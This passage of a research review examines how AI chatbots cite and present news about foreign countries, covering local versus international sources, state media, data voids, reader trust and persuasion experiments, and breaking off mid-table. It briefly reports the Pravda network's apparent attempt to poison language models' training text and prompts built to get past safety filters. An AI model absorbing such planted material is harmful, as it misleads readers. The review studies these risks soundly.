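Chatbots mostly cite international organisations when asked about crises in African countries. African Arguments' *When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible* describes an index of 1,083 citations from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity, given in response to questions about conflict, hunger, displacement and similar subjects in ten African countries. United Nations agencies and other multilateral bodies received 68.8% of the citations, while organisations based in the country concerned received 5.5%. The ten most-cited organisations, led by UNICEF, accounted for 58.8%.

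Kenya accounted for 31 of the 60 domestic citations, perhaps partly because many humanitarian organisations have their regional offices in Nairobi. No domestic sources appeared among 100 citations about the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Sudan also had none, and Somalia had only one.

All the questions were in English, which puts Congolese organisations that publish in French at a disadvantage. The index also doesn't show how many suitable local sources existed for each question. Some platforms gave incomplete information about their sources. ChatGPT's information was complete, and its answers followed a similar pattern, with 7.2% of citations going to domestic sources and 70.9% to UN or multilateral bodies.

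The 5.5% is not comparable with the Latin American figures, because that audit counted only news outlets. The subject also partly explains the figure. UN agencies collect much of the data on displacement and hunger, so a chatbot that cites them for the number of refugees is often citing the best source. They are less useful on politics, because an agency that needs a government's cooperation to deliver food may be reluctant to write that the government caused the shortage. Questions about a Kenyan court or a Nigerian party would probably bring up different sources, but the index didn't include any such questions.

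### News summaries for users in different countries

Timothy Koskie examined 434 news summaries that Microsoft's Copilot produced for a user in Australia. According to the University of Sydney's *AI sidelines Australian journalism, new study finds* (2026), only about a fifth linked to Australian media, and over half of the most-cited websites were American. Three of the seven prompts produced no Australian sources.

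The study used prompts that Copilot suggested, such as requests for the top global news stories, so a low share of Australian sources is not surprising. The study is better evidence of what Australians see when they ask for "the news" than of what foreigners see when they ask about Australian politics.

BhanuSree, Saidivya and colleagues ran a similar test covering 18 countries in *Using LLMs for News*. Over six days in February 2026, they gave three chatbots the prompt "Give me todays news" through connections that made the user appear to be in each country. The United States featured prominently in the answers wherever the user seemed to be. The researchers counted the places mentioned rather than the sources cited, and a local newspaper can also report on the United States.

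The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* may provide better evidence on national politics. The center, which was also behind the expert study of 15 countries, tests nine AI systems in English and each country's main local language. It chose the first ten countries, including Hungary, Serbia, India and the Philippines, partly to cover different risks of governments or their allies capturing the media.

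### State media among the sources

Some of the outlets that chatbots cite belong to governments. In *AI-Amplified Narratives*, a memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, Siskind (2026) reported that 57% of chatbot responses cited "state-aligned propaganda". The foundation is a Washington think tank that advocates a hard line against Iran, China, Russia and other American adversaries. In October and November 2025, its researchers put about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and ended every prompt with "Cite your sources."

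The 57% figure depends heavily on what counts as propaganda. The foundation's own experts labelled each outlet, and the most-cited one on their list was Al Jazeera, which Qatar's government funds. The State Media Monitor ratings that Li and colleagues used give the label some independent support, since they also class Al Jazeera as state-controlled. But those ratings describe who can influence an outlet, not whether what it publishes is propaganda, and the memo applies the propaganda label to every article from these outlets.

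Some of the percentages also give an exaggerated impression. The memo says that models directed users to Al Jazeera "52 percent of the time", in 228 citations. Three models answering 180 questions would give about 540 answers, so 228 citations could not appear in 52% of them. The figure makes sense only as the share of questions for which at least one model cited Al Jazeera. The finding that Pravda and TASS appeared for 20% of the neutral questions about Ukraine is based on roughly four questions out of about 20.

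In one of Siskind's examples, ChatGPT wrote that Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza, but the pages it cited had headline figures of 70% and 81%. Siskind presents this as state-aligned sources adding bias, but the three figures may measure different things, since the 70% referred to "no-go zones" and the 81% included areas under displacement orders. A reader who clicked through to those pages would have trouble telling which explanation was right.

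Siskind attributes the prevalence of state media to the paywalls and crawler blocks of large Western newspapers, but doesn't test that explanation in the memo. The models also changed during the study, and Claude began answering some questions from "general knowledge" without naming a source.

The wording of a question affects how often state media appear. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested four chatbots on the war in Ukraine in five European languages. Russian state outlets, or sites tied to the Russian state, appeared in 18% of the 300 responses. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded material supporting a pro-Russian view. The language of the question made little difference.

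State material can also reach a chatbot through a third country. ChatGPT cited an article by the Russian state outlet RT that an obscure Azerbaijani site had reposted. The European Union has blocked RT since 2022, but most chatbots still give users access to content from sanctioned Russian outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

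### What happens when a model reads state media

Counting citations doesn't show whether a source changed the answer. In October 2026, Li and colleagues controlled what four models could retrieve to test whether sources changed the models' answers. Each of their 720 questions asked the model to choose which country one of 251 disputed territories belongs to. The models answered with no documents, with Wikipedia articles, or with articles from the state media of the countries involved.

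The wording of those articles might sway a model. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it.

In some tests, a model received articles only from the country whose language the question was in, such as Russian outlets for a question in Russian. The answers then shifted towards that country's claims, and they shifted more when the articles were in English, presumably for foreign readers, than when they were in the country's own language. With the English articles, answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R matched Wikipedia at least twice as often when the question was in the language of the country that controlled the territory as when it was in the languages of its rivals.

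Li and colleagues could not tell whether the English articles were more one-sided or the models were more easily influenced by English text. Either possibility matters to a reader outside the country, because a search in English is more likely to find a government's foreign-language service than its domestic one.

In other tests, the model saw articles from all the claimants together. Its answers varied less between languages but agreed least with Wikipedia. Overall, state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 comparisons, raised it in 2 and made little difference in 6. Wikipedia articles raised agreement in 7 of 8.

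Li and colleagues call agreement with Wikipedia "factuality", which gives an advantage to a model that has just read Wikipedia. The shift towards each government's claims is the stronger finding, because it doesn't depend on Wikipedia being right. Real chatbots also search a much wider range of pages than one country's state media, so the test is closest to real use in languages where a state's outlets dominate what is available. The models, which included GPT-4o, were several generations old, and territorial disputes are an extreme case because governments contradict each other directly.

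### Sites built for chatbots

Unlike Al Jazeera and RT, which write for people, the Pravda network of more than 190 pro-Russian websites may exist mainly to influence language models. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages, cites investigations that found the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Its apparent aim was to flood models' training text, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". TildeOpen's developers filtered Russian state propaganda, including this network, out of their training text, and they know of no earlier model whose developers did the same.

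Other sites imitate the local press. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that chatbots mistook Russian disinformation sites for legitimate local news outlets. A resident might know that no such newspaper exists, but a plausible local name makes the site look more trustworthy to an outside reader.

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised the report for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim in order to flag it as disinformation. They ran their own test on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, entering 13 prompts repeatedly from Britain and Switzerland.

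Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Only four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a false claim, but just one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. About a third of the others presented the network's material as one side of "conflicting reports", which could make it look more respectable than it is.

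### Manipulation or missing coverage

Alyukov and colleagues suggest that data voids, rather than grooming, explain the Pravda links. A data void is a subject with few reliable pages, so a search brings up whatever remains. The team reasoned that successful grooming should have made Pravda links appear in answers to many kinds of question. Instead, 14 of the 34 came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 from the team's own equally specific ones, about subjects such as alleged biological laboratories in Armenia. The widely debunked claims in the other prompts had plenty of better sources.

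This is good evidence that missing coverage matters, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. A campaign might deliberately publish on subjects that nobody else covers, and its links would then appear only in answers to obscure questions, as they did here. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. Riddle argues that their findings are compatible with NewsGuard's, because propaganda does best where reliable information is scarce. The links come from live search, so they can't show whether the network has influenced a model's training.

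The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which assesses disinformation risks online, studied such gaps in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about contested or false claims that pro-Kremlin sites promoted and mainstream outlets had barely covered. About 70% of each model's 128 answers repeated the claim, though some of these went on to question or reject it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

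One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. GDI says it had not. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact, so an outside reader who asked once would see only one of these. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

GDI also tried blocking Claude from using 191 known pro-Kremlin sites. These sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim was similar (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is small, but the same claims may have spread to sites not on the list, or Claude may still have lacked a good source once the bad ones were removed.

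The largest study, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), found much less propaganda. Greene and Shapiro put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 responses. Fewer than 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, even on questions drawn from propaganda, and the rate was lower on ordinary questions about Ukraine. Pravda sites appeared occasionally, but far less often than reliable news sources.

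The British think tank Demos got a result between these. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian propaganda organisation. About one in six answers supported or strengthened the claim, 31% used the material without mentioning its origin, and 52% rejected the claim outright.

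Together, the studies suggest that the result depends largely on the questions:

| Study | Subject of the questions | Answers that supported the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Greene and Shapiro | Propaganda themes and news about Ukraine | Under 10% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Pravda network claims, mostly obscure | 5% |
| Demos | Claims by one Russian organisation | About 17% |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |

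The studies used different models and definitions, so small differences between their results mean little. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a further test, in which NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots with false claims from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the claims and were better than search engines at not spreading them. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

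Almost all this research concerns the war in Ukraine, one of the best-covered subjects in the world. Data voids are probably more common in the domestic politics of a small country, where foreign newspapers may not cover a dispute over a provincial governor. A subject can also be well covered in one language and almost absent in another. If twenty Mexican newspapers have investigated a candidate for judge but no one has written about the candidate in English, a chatbot that searches only in English will miss their reporting, and a party, a lobbyist or a foreign government could fill the void with its own English-language articles.

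### Domestic, foreign and independent sources

A domestic source isn't necessarily independent, though the Latin American and African studies treat a low share of domestic sources as a problem. Kerche and colleagues assigned outlets to countries by web address, registration or readership, and checked the most common ones by hand. A method like this counts a news site controlled by a president as domestic, but may count one run by journalists in exile as foreign.

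Readers who trust the national broadcaster at home might wrongly assume that another country's is similar. In the 2025 ratings that Li and colleagues used, all the Norwegian state and public media pages came from independent outlets, and all the Hungarian, Serbian and Egyptian ones came from controlled outlets. Private outlets may also depend on the government, through their owners or state advertising.

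State-controlled outlets can still report accurately. An owner's interests matter most on subjects where the owner has something to lose, so Al Jazeera's coverage of Qatar's ruling family deserves more suspicion than its coverage of a Taiwanese election. A government publication may even be the best source, as Mexico's official gazette is for the date of the country's next judicial election.

Foreign sources, such as the OAS observers in Mexico, can report what domestic ones leave out, especially under heavy censorship. But they may know the country less well or rely on a few English-speaking contacts. Kerche and colleagues recommend a mix of local and international sources.

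A mix of sources helps only if each got its information independently. For Volnoye, Claude found reports from Sputnik and TASS, but both cited the same statement from Russia's defence ministry.

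## How readers without local knowledge judge and use the answers

The sources listed with a chatbot's answer help only readers who open them and can tell good sources from poor ones. Most research on how people judge these answers has studied Americans reading about American subjects, so it is only indirect evidence of how, for example, a Norwegian would judge an answer about Mexico.

### Telling true from false

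Many people who get news from chatbots don't know whether to believe it. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports a survey of 5,153 US adults in August 2025. About a quarter got news from chatbots at least rarely. Of those, 33% said they generally found it difficult to tell what was true, 24% found it easy, and 42% were not sure. About half of them at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate.

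People can report only the errors they notice. Someone who finds it easy to tell what is true may have good judgement or may have believed the errors. In one survey, 59% of people under 30 who use chatbots for news said they at least sometimes saw inaccurate news, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. Younger people may ask different questions, catch more errors or be more suspicious, and the survey can't separate these explanations. It also had no questions about foreign news. A foreign reader who has never noticed a chatbot make a mistake about Mexico may not know enough to notice one.

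The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Using a chatbot may build trust, or people who already trust chatbots may be more willing to use them. A third of those who use chatbots for news have asked one to assess how reliable a news source is, and this use ranks highly in Hong Kong, Turkey and Hungary. A reader without local knowledge who does this relies on the same model to answer the question and to judge the sources for that answer.

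To learn whether people can tell true from false, researchers would have to show them answers containing known errors and count how many they catch, which a survey cannot do.

### Which answers people prefer

Users' choices between answers give some idea of what they value. The AI Search Arena is a website where people put a question to two AI search models and pick the better answer. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) analysed conversations on the site from March to May 2025 with 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. To study preferences, Yang used 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user chose a winner.

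Yang fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score based on features such as its length and the share of its news citations that go to high-quality outlets. The probability that a user prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the same function as in the earlier formula for recall, so two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. Longer answers won more often. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited news had a statistically significant effect.

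Users may still care about sources despite this result. Depending on the company, 90% to 96% of the news citations with a quality rating went to high-quality outlets, and only about 1% went to right-leaning ones, so users seldom had to choose between a high-quality outlet and a low-quality one. Few of the questions were political. The leaning scores are also based on which American voters share an outlet's articles on Twitter, so they are a poor guide to whether a Hungarian news site favours the government.

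If developers use ratings like these in post-training, they will reward longer answers without rewarding better sources.

### Whether readers open citations

Browsing records show that people rarely follow the links in AI summaries. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked 900 US adults throughout March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google places above the ordinary results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one.

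The team could not show that the summaries caused the drop in clicks, although the drop remained after they controlled for each person's habits and the form of the query. They also reloaded the searches in April to see which produced a summary, so some of the pages people saw in March may have been different. The 1% figure covers searches of every kind, including many that nobody would bother to check.

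People checked citations more often in one experiment, but still not much. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 participants each ask ChatGPT ten questions on any subject and rate the answers for trustworthiness from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, which for some participants were random links taken from other people's questions. Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address, and the researchers recorded whether they used the mouse to check one. About 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one during the experiment.

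In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) told participants to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, but participants still seldom clicked the references. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The study had only 12 participants, all undergraduates, so the exact click rates mean little.

People say they click far more often than this. According to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*, 42% of those who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source. The share ranges from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea.

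| Source | What it measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Visits to pages with an AI Overview that led to a click on a cited source | 1% |
| Ding and colleagues | Answers with citations where the participant checked one | 9.8% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicks on references in ChatGPT, the highest of nine chatbots | About 12% |
| Press Gazette | People who say they always or often click through | 42% |

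These rates measure different things. The survey covers people who choose to get news from chatbots, who may be more curious about sources than someone looking up a recipe on Google. But the gap is so large that people probably also overstate how often they click.

Citations increase trust even when nobody opens them. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though relevant citations increased trust more. Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The effect was small, with the number of citations accounting for about 0.7% of the variation in ratings, based on the published test statistic.

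Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. Participants saw Google's AI answers to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime, and rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. Reference links raised trust, and broken or made-up links raised it as much as valid ones. Random links may have done worse in the smaller experiment because a link to an unrelated subject is easy to spot. Readers unfamiliar with Mexico would find a made-up article about its courts harder to spot because they don't know what the real coverage looks like.

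The two experiments differ on who checks answers. Participants in Ding and colleagues' study gave lower ratings to answers they had checked, which fits the idea that people check when they are suspicious. Li and Aral found that people who trusted AI search more clicked more but spent less time evaluating the results. People click for different reasons, and the Reuters Institute found that chatbot users are more likely than search users to click to verify the news. If doubt prompts people to verify, outside readers may verify less than residents, because less in an answer will look wrong to them.

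### Whether stated uncertainty helps

A chatbot could warn readers about the claims it is least sure of. Li and Aral tested one way to do this, highlighting uncertain text in orange and confident text in green. Highlighting reduced participants' trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, whether it marked low or high confidence. However, participants saw either orange alone or both colours, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to an answer marked as certain throughout.

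The experiment also measured trust rather than misplaced reliance, which is believing false claims. Suppose a reader sees 90 true claims and 10 false ones and believes 80% of each, forming 72 true beliefs and 8 false ones. If a warning lowers both rates to 60%, the reader forms 54 true beliefs and 6 false ones. That is 2 fewer false beliefs but also 18 fewer true ones, and one belief in ten is still false.

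To reduce misplaced reliance without this drawback, a warning must lower belief in false claims more than in true ones. For that to happen, the model's confidence must be a reasonable guide to its accuracy, and GPT-6 Luna's was not when it answered V-Dem's questions. Readers must also pay attention to where the warning appears instead of doubting the whole answer. Li and Aral's trust ratings covered whole answers, so they can't show whether readers do this.

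### Whether chatbots persuade people more on unfamiliar subjects

A slanted answer does more harm if it changes what the reader thinks. Several experiments have measured how much chatbots shift political opinions, but those described here did not ask people about another country's domestic politics.

On familiar American issues, how far a model sways people depends largely on whether someone has told it to argue a side. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 1,523 US participants consider proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the team randomly assigned participants to a three-minute chat with a model or to no chat. They told some models to argue for one side and others only to stay on topic. Models told to argue moved people towards their side by 10.6 percentage points more than the others did.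 The others had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), even though the team had chosen ones with measurable political leanings.

Aldahoul and colleagues also checked whether people who followed less news or had less interest in politics changed their views more, and found no difference. This is weak evidence about outside readers, because even Americans who rarely follow the news have heard about gun control, and many have an opinion on it, while the Norwegian reader may never have thought about how Mexico chooses its judges.

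Other experiments used more obscure subjects. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 American Democrats and Republicans used GPT-3.5 to learn about topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end, and the Lacey Act, a law from 1900. About 81% of participants' first messages asked what the topic was, as an outside reader might. Some participants unknowingly used a version instructed to give liberal or conservative answers.

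On topics that liberals usually support, the odds of a more conservative shift in opinion were about four times as high with the conservative version as with a neutral one, for people in both parties. The liberal version had no further effect on those topics because the neutral version had already moved people in a liberal direction. The neutral version's effect could be a sign of slant, but people may also reasonably form an opinion when they learn what a law does.

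Fisher and colleagues report that the results held among participants with no prior knowledge of the topics, although they note in an appendix that an effect among Republicans was no longer statistically significant in that smaller group. The study didn't include familiar topics, so it can't show that ignorance made the effect larger. The topic closest to foreign affairs was whether a country should act alone internationally.

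Even accurate answers can influence opinions. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events in US history, the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read factually accurate ones by GPT-4o. Those who read GPT-4o's default summaries then gave slightly more liberal opinions on related issues, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale versus 3.47 for those who read Wikipedia's. The difference is 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary).

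This appears to conflict with Aldahoul and colleagues' finding that models with no instruction to argue had no effect. Readers' familiarity with the events may explain the difference. In PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Karell said that the effect probably arose because few people knew the events, and that well-known ones such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced none. The experiment didn't test this, and the studies also differed in that one used conversations and the other used written summaries.

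Follow-up questions may increase a chatbot's influence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested adults in Britain and found that a conversation with a model trying to persuade them was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained a month later.

Survey experiments like these may overstate the effects of everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 US voters a chatbot to use as they liked. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The effect on users' views was 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation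 at the end had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale.

The quiet approach had little effect partly because the subject seldom came up. Even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to the site, 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned. This limit doesn't apply to outside readers, who raise the subject themselves. In a separate test from the same project that is closer to their situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a balanced or a favourable view. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was 0.101 three weeks later.

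*The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that outside readers would protect themselves by discounting what a Chinese model writes about China. Participants discussed controversial topics with GPT-4o after reading that it was either an American or a Chinese model, and the label made no difference to how persuasive the model was.

The evidence suggests that a slanted answer can shift opinions on unfamiliar subjects, but not that it shifts them more than opinions on familiar ones. A direct test might have Norwegians discuss both Norwegian and Mexican courts with equally slanted models, and compare how far their opinions about each moved.

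### When not knowing a country matters

Outside readers are likely to rely on a chatbot more than local readers do, because they have no other account or experience of their own to compare its answer with. They may also judge an answer by how well it reads, and models write about Haiti as fluently as about France. If their question contains a mistake, the chatbot may not correct it.

A wrong answer usually harms these readers less than it would harm a resident. The Norwegian reader can't vote in Mexico, and it may make no difference to their life whether the country has nine Supreme Court justices or eleven. They may also gain more than a resident would, because they start out knowing less. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments in which people recalled more facts after reading AI summaries of historical events than after reading blog posts by experts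 or Wikipedia articles. Someone who would otherwise read nothing may still be better off with an answer that gets a date wrong.

Other outside readers have much more at stake:

- A journalist covering an unfamiliar country on a deadline can pass an error on to thousands of people, and other chatbots may later cite the article.
- An asylum official may have to decide whether members of an opposition party are in danger at home. One wrong answer about the party could affect every applicant who belongs to it, and the applicants bear the cost.
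- An investor may want to know whether the courts will enforce a contract against the government, which depends on how power works in practice as well as on the law.
- Diaspora voters live abroad but can vote in the country's elections, and old knowledge of its parties could make them confident about facts that have changed.

Some readers have protections that a casual reader lacks. A journalist may have an editor who knows the country, and an investor can hire a local lawyer. These help only if they think to use them, and a clear, confident answer may make that seem unnecessary.

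Small effects on casual readers can also add up, because these readers vote at home for governments that set trade, aid and asylum policy toward countries like Mexico.

### The chance that a whole answer is right

Accuracy scores usually describe single claims, but an answer about a country's politics may contain ten or more. If each of ten claims has a 90% chance of being right, and they are independent, the chance that all ten are right is:

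0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

At 80% per claim, the chance falls to 11%:

| Chance that each claim is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 71% | 3% | 2.9 |

These rates are realistic because they roughly match scores in the same-day news test by Suzgun and colleagues, from the best multiple-choice results down to the average for written answers. That test used specific questions about news details, so a general account of a party system could be more or less accurate.

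In practice, errors probably cluster, so if one claim is wrong, others are more likely to be wrong too. A chatbot that takes Mexico's court rules from a page written in 2024 may get the date of the next election, the way the Court sits and several other details wrong together. In the extreme case, all ten claims come from one page that has a 90% chance of being entirely right and is otherwise entirely wrong, so the whole answer has a 90% chance of being right. With two such pages, each supplying five claims, the chance is 0.9², or 81%. If errors cluster, the true figure lies between 35%, the figure for independent errors, and 90%.

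Clustering leaves the average share of wrong claims at one in ten in each of these cases, but it makes flawless answers more common and bad answers worse. It also affects what a reader learns from checking. If exactly one claim in ten is wrong, a reader who checks one at random has a 10% chance of finding it. If all ten depend on the same page, checking any one of them will show whether the rest are right.

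The calculation gives every claim equal weight and does not count omissions. A casual reader who wants to know roughly why Mexico changed its courts can tolerate a wrong date, but not a wrong account of who proposed the reform. A journalist who publishes all ten claims needs all of them to be right.

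## How answers should change for readers who cannot check them

Developers can train chatbots to show readers which claims in an answer are unreliable, because they can't make every claim right. Readers can also ask for such answers. Proposals range from dating each fact to asking what the reader needs the answer for. Researchers have tested few of these changes directly, so much of the evidence comes from studies of the mistakes the changes would prevent.

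### Facts, judgements and dates

An answer about the Mexican reform can state the date of the first judicial vote as fact, but it should present any verdict on the new Supreme Court's independence as a judgement. Models can already do this fairly well when the question makes clear whose view it is asking about. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, asked three models about the positions of German and Dutch parties and found that they seldom praised or criticised a position, or presented a party's opinion as fact.

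Deciding which claims are settled is hard because a government can make a fact look disputed just by denying it. It is better to check whether a claim has good evidence, such as an official record or several independent accounts, than whether anyone disagrees with it. If disagreement were the test, a defence ministry's unsupported claim to have captured a village would become one side of a debate. Weighing evidence takes judgement, and a model that knows little about a country may judge badly.

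When a claim is disputed, an answer should name who in the country holds each view. Outside readers can look up a named party or bar association, which they can't do with a phrase like "critics say." Kerche and colleagues cite research showing that models can reduce several viewpoints in their source documents to one. Naming each side's supporters makes that loss easier to notice.

Naming who holds each view can introduce errors, because chatbots often attribute statements to the wrong source. It can also mislead readers about how much support each view has. An answer that quotes one law professor for a reform and one against it suggests an even split, even if nine in ten law professors oppose it. The answer should therefore include a rough estimate of the support for each view, although for many countries nobody has measured it.

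A model can date its information in a few words. "The next vote is due in 2027, according to a page from 2024" is out of date, but it at least shows the reader what to check. The date has to be that of the law or page the information came from. A model that writes "as of December 2026" above a fact it learned from a 2024 page makes the problem worse, because the old fact then looks current.

### National-language sources and their owners

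Searching in Spanish would give a chatbot more of the Mexican press, but this helps only if the model can use what it finds. *XRAG* (2025), an experiment by Liu and others on documents in several languages, is a fairly demanding test of this. To answer each question, a model had to combine two related news articles and ignore others added as distractions. According to Kerche and colleagues, models answered 61.6% of the questions correctly with the documents translated into English and 57.6% with the originals. That loss is modest if the alternative is having no article on the subject.

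But search doesn't always improve a model's answers about a country. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) compared models working from memory with models given either Google search, in Gemini's case, or a purpose-built collection of facts about cultures. According to Kerche and colleagues' summary, search made Gemini slightly more accurate, and the collection had mixed effects. Search also made stereotyped answers more likely on tests designed to catch them, and it didn't make open-ended stories more culturally familiar. The study concerned culture, but political clichés may be just as common on the web. A search about a country known abroad for coups may well return articles that explain all of its politics through coups.

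A chatbot should search in both English and the national language, even though this makes answers slower and more expensive. Searching only in the national language would also be a mistake, because in the Latin American audit, search engines drew on a wider range of outlets for foreigners asking in English than for locals.

Developers probably have some control over how many domestic sources appear. Kerche and colleagues cite a study of Google News home pages, where domestic outlets supplied 88.9% of the sources in Brazil, 78.3% in Mexico and 63% in Colombia. In their own audit, domestic sources averaged 41.3% when locals used search engines. The two studies cover different products and countries, but the difference suggests that a service built around a country's press can show a much larger share of domestic sources.

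The answer should also say who owns the outlets it cites, because an outside reader won't know, for example, that a newspaper belongs to a minister's brother. Developers would need a reliable list of owners, and ratings of state media leave out private outlets that depend on government advertising. Readers can also use a label as an excuse to dismiss everything an outlet publishes. One compromise is to mention the owner only when the owner has a stake in the subject.

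### Mistaken questions and unfamiliar parties

Chatbots often fail to correct a false premise, and foreign readers who start from one rarely notice the mistake. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

A model can also reject a premise without good reason, so more correction isn't always better. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on pairs of hypothetical conflicts that were identical except that the aggressor and the target swapped places. All the conflicts were set in the future, so training data could not confirm or refute them. For pairs of countries in conflict or political tension, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise in one version and accepted it in the other in 22.3% of cases. A larger Qwen model did so in 14.2%, and the other five models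 in at most 2.8%.

A chatbot might tell a reader that a real event from last month never happened, and it might be more likely to do this for some countries than others. When it corrects a reader, it should therefore give its evidence. If it has none, it should say that it can't confirm the event.

Party labels cause misunderstandings that are harder to notice. The Dutch VVD is a centre-right liberal party, but an American who hears "liberal" will think of the left. An answer can avoid this problem by describing what a party wants on a few important issues, who votes for it and which parties it governs with. This also helps models, since written definitions brought two models' placements of Middle Eastern parties closer together.

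Some comparisons to parties the reader already knows are worth keeping. A Norwegian with one minute may learn more from the name of a roughly similar Norwegian party than from a list of policies. The comparison does little harm if the answer also explains where the two parties differ, for example that they agree on taxes but not on the courts.

### Comparing models and asking about purpose

Readers who can't judge one answer can put the question to several models and look for disagreements. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 erred in opposite directions when rating democracies, so a reader who compared them would have known that at least one was wrong, but not which to believe. Taking the majority answer doesn't solve this, because models can share a mistake.

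Few readers will go to this trouble, since they rarely open even one citation. A developer could run the comparison automatically and show only the disagreements, though each answer would cost more to produce.

A chatbot could also ask what the answer is for. An investor asking about Mexican judges needs more detail than a student might. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for models already included asking clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). There is only indirect evidence that asking would improve political answers. Asking also delays the answer, and some people have good reasons not to explain themselves, such as having relatives in the country. A chatbot can avoid both problems by answering first and then adding a sentence on what would matter for a contract or an asylum case.

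### Party positions with missing or conflicting evidence

*Polistemics* comes closest to testing whether models can do what these proposals require. Peters and colleagues used voting guides for the 2025 national elections in Germany and the Netherlands, in which parties say whether they agree with a list of policy statements and explain why. They had a language model rewrite the explanations as short passages of similar length and style. They then gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash a passage, either intact or altered, and asked for the party's position.

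Three smaller models judged each answer by majority vote, using yes-or-no questions. These covered whether the answer was faithful to the passage, whether it was impartial, and whether its certainty matched the evidence. These are the average scores for Germany:

| Condition | What the model received | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A passage explaining the party's position | 97% |
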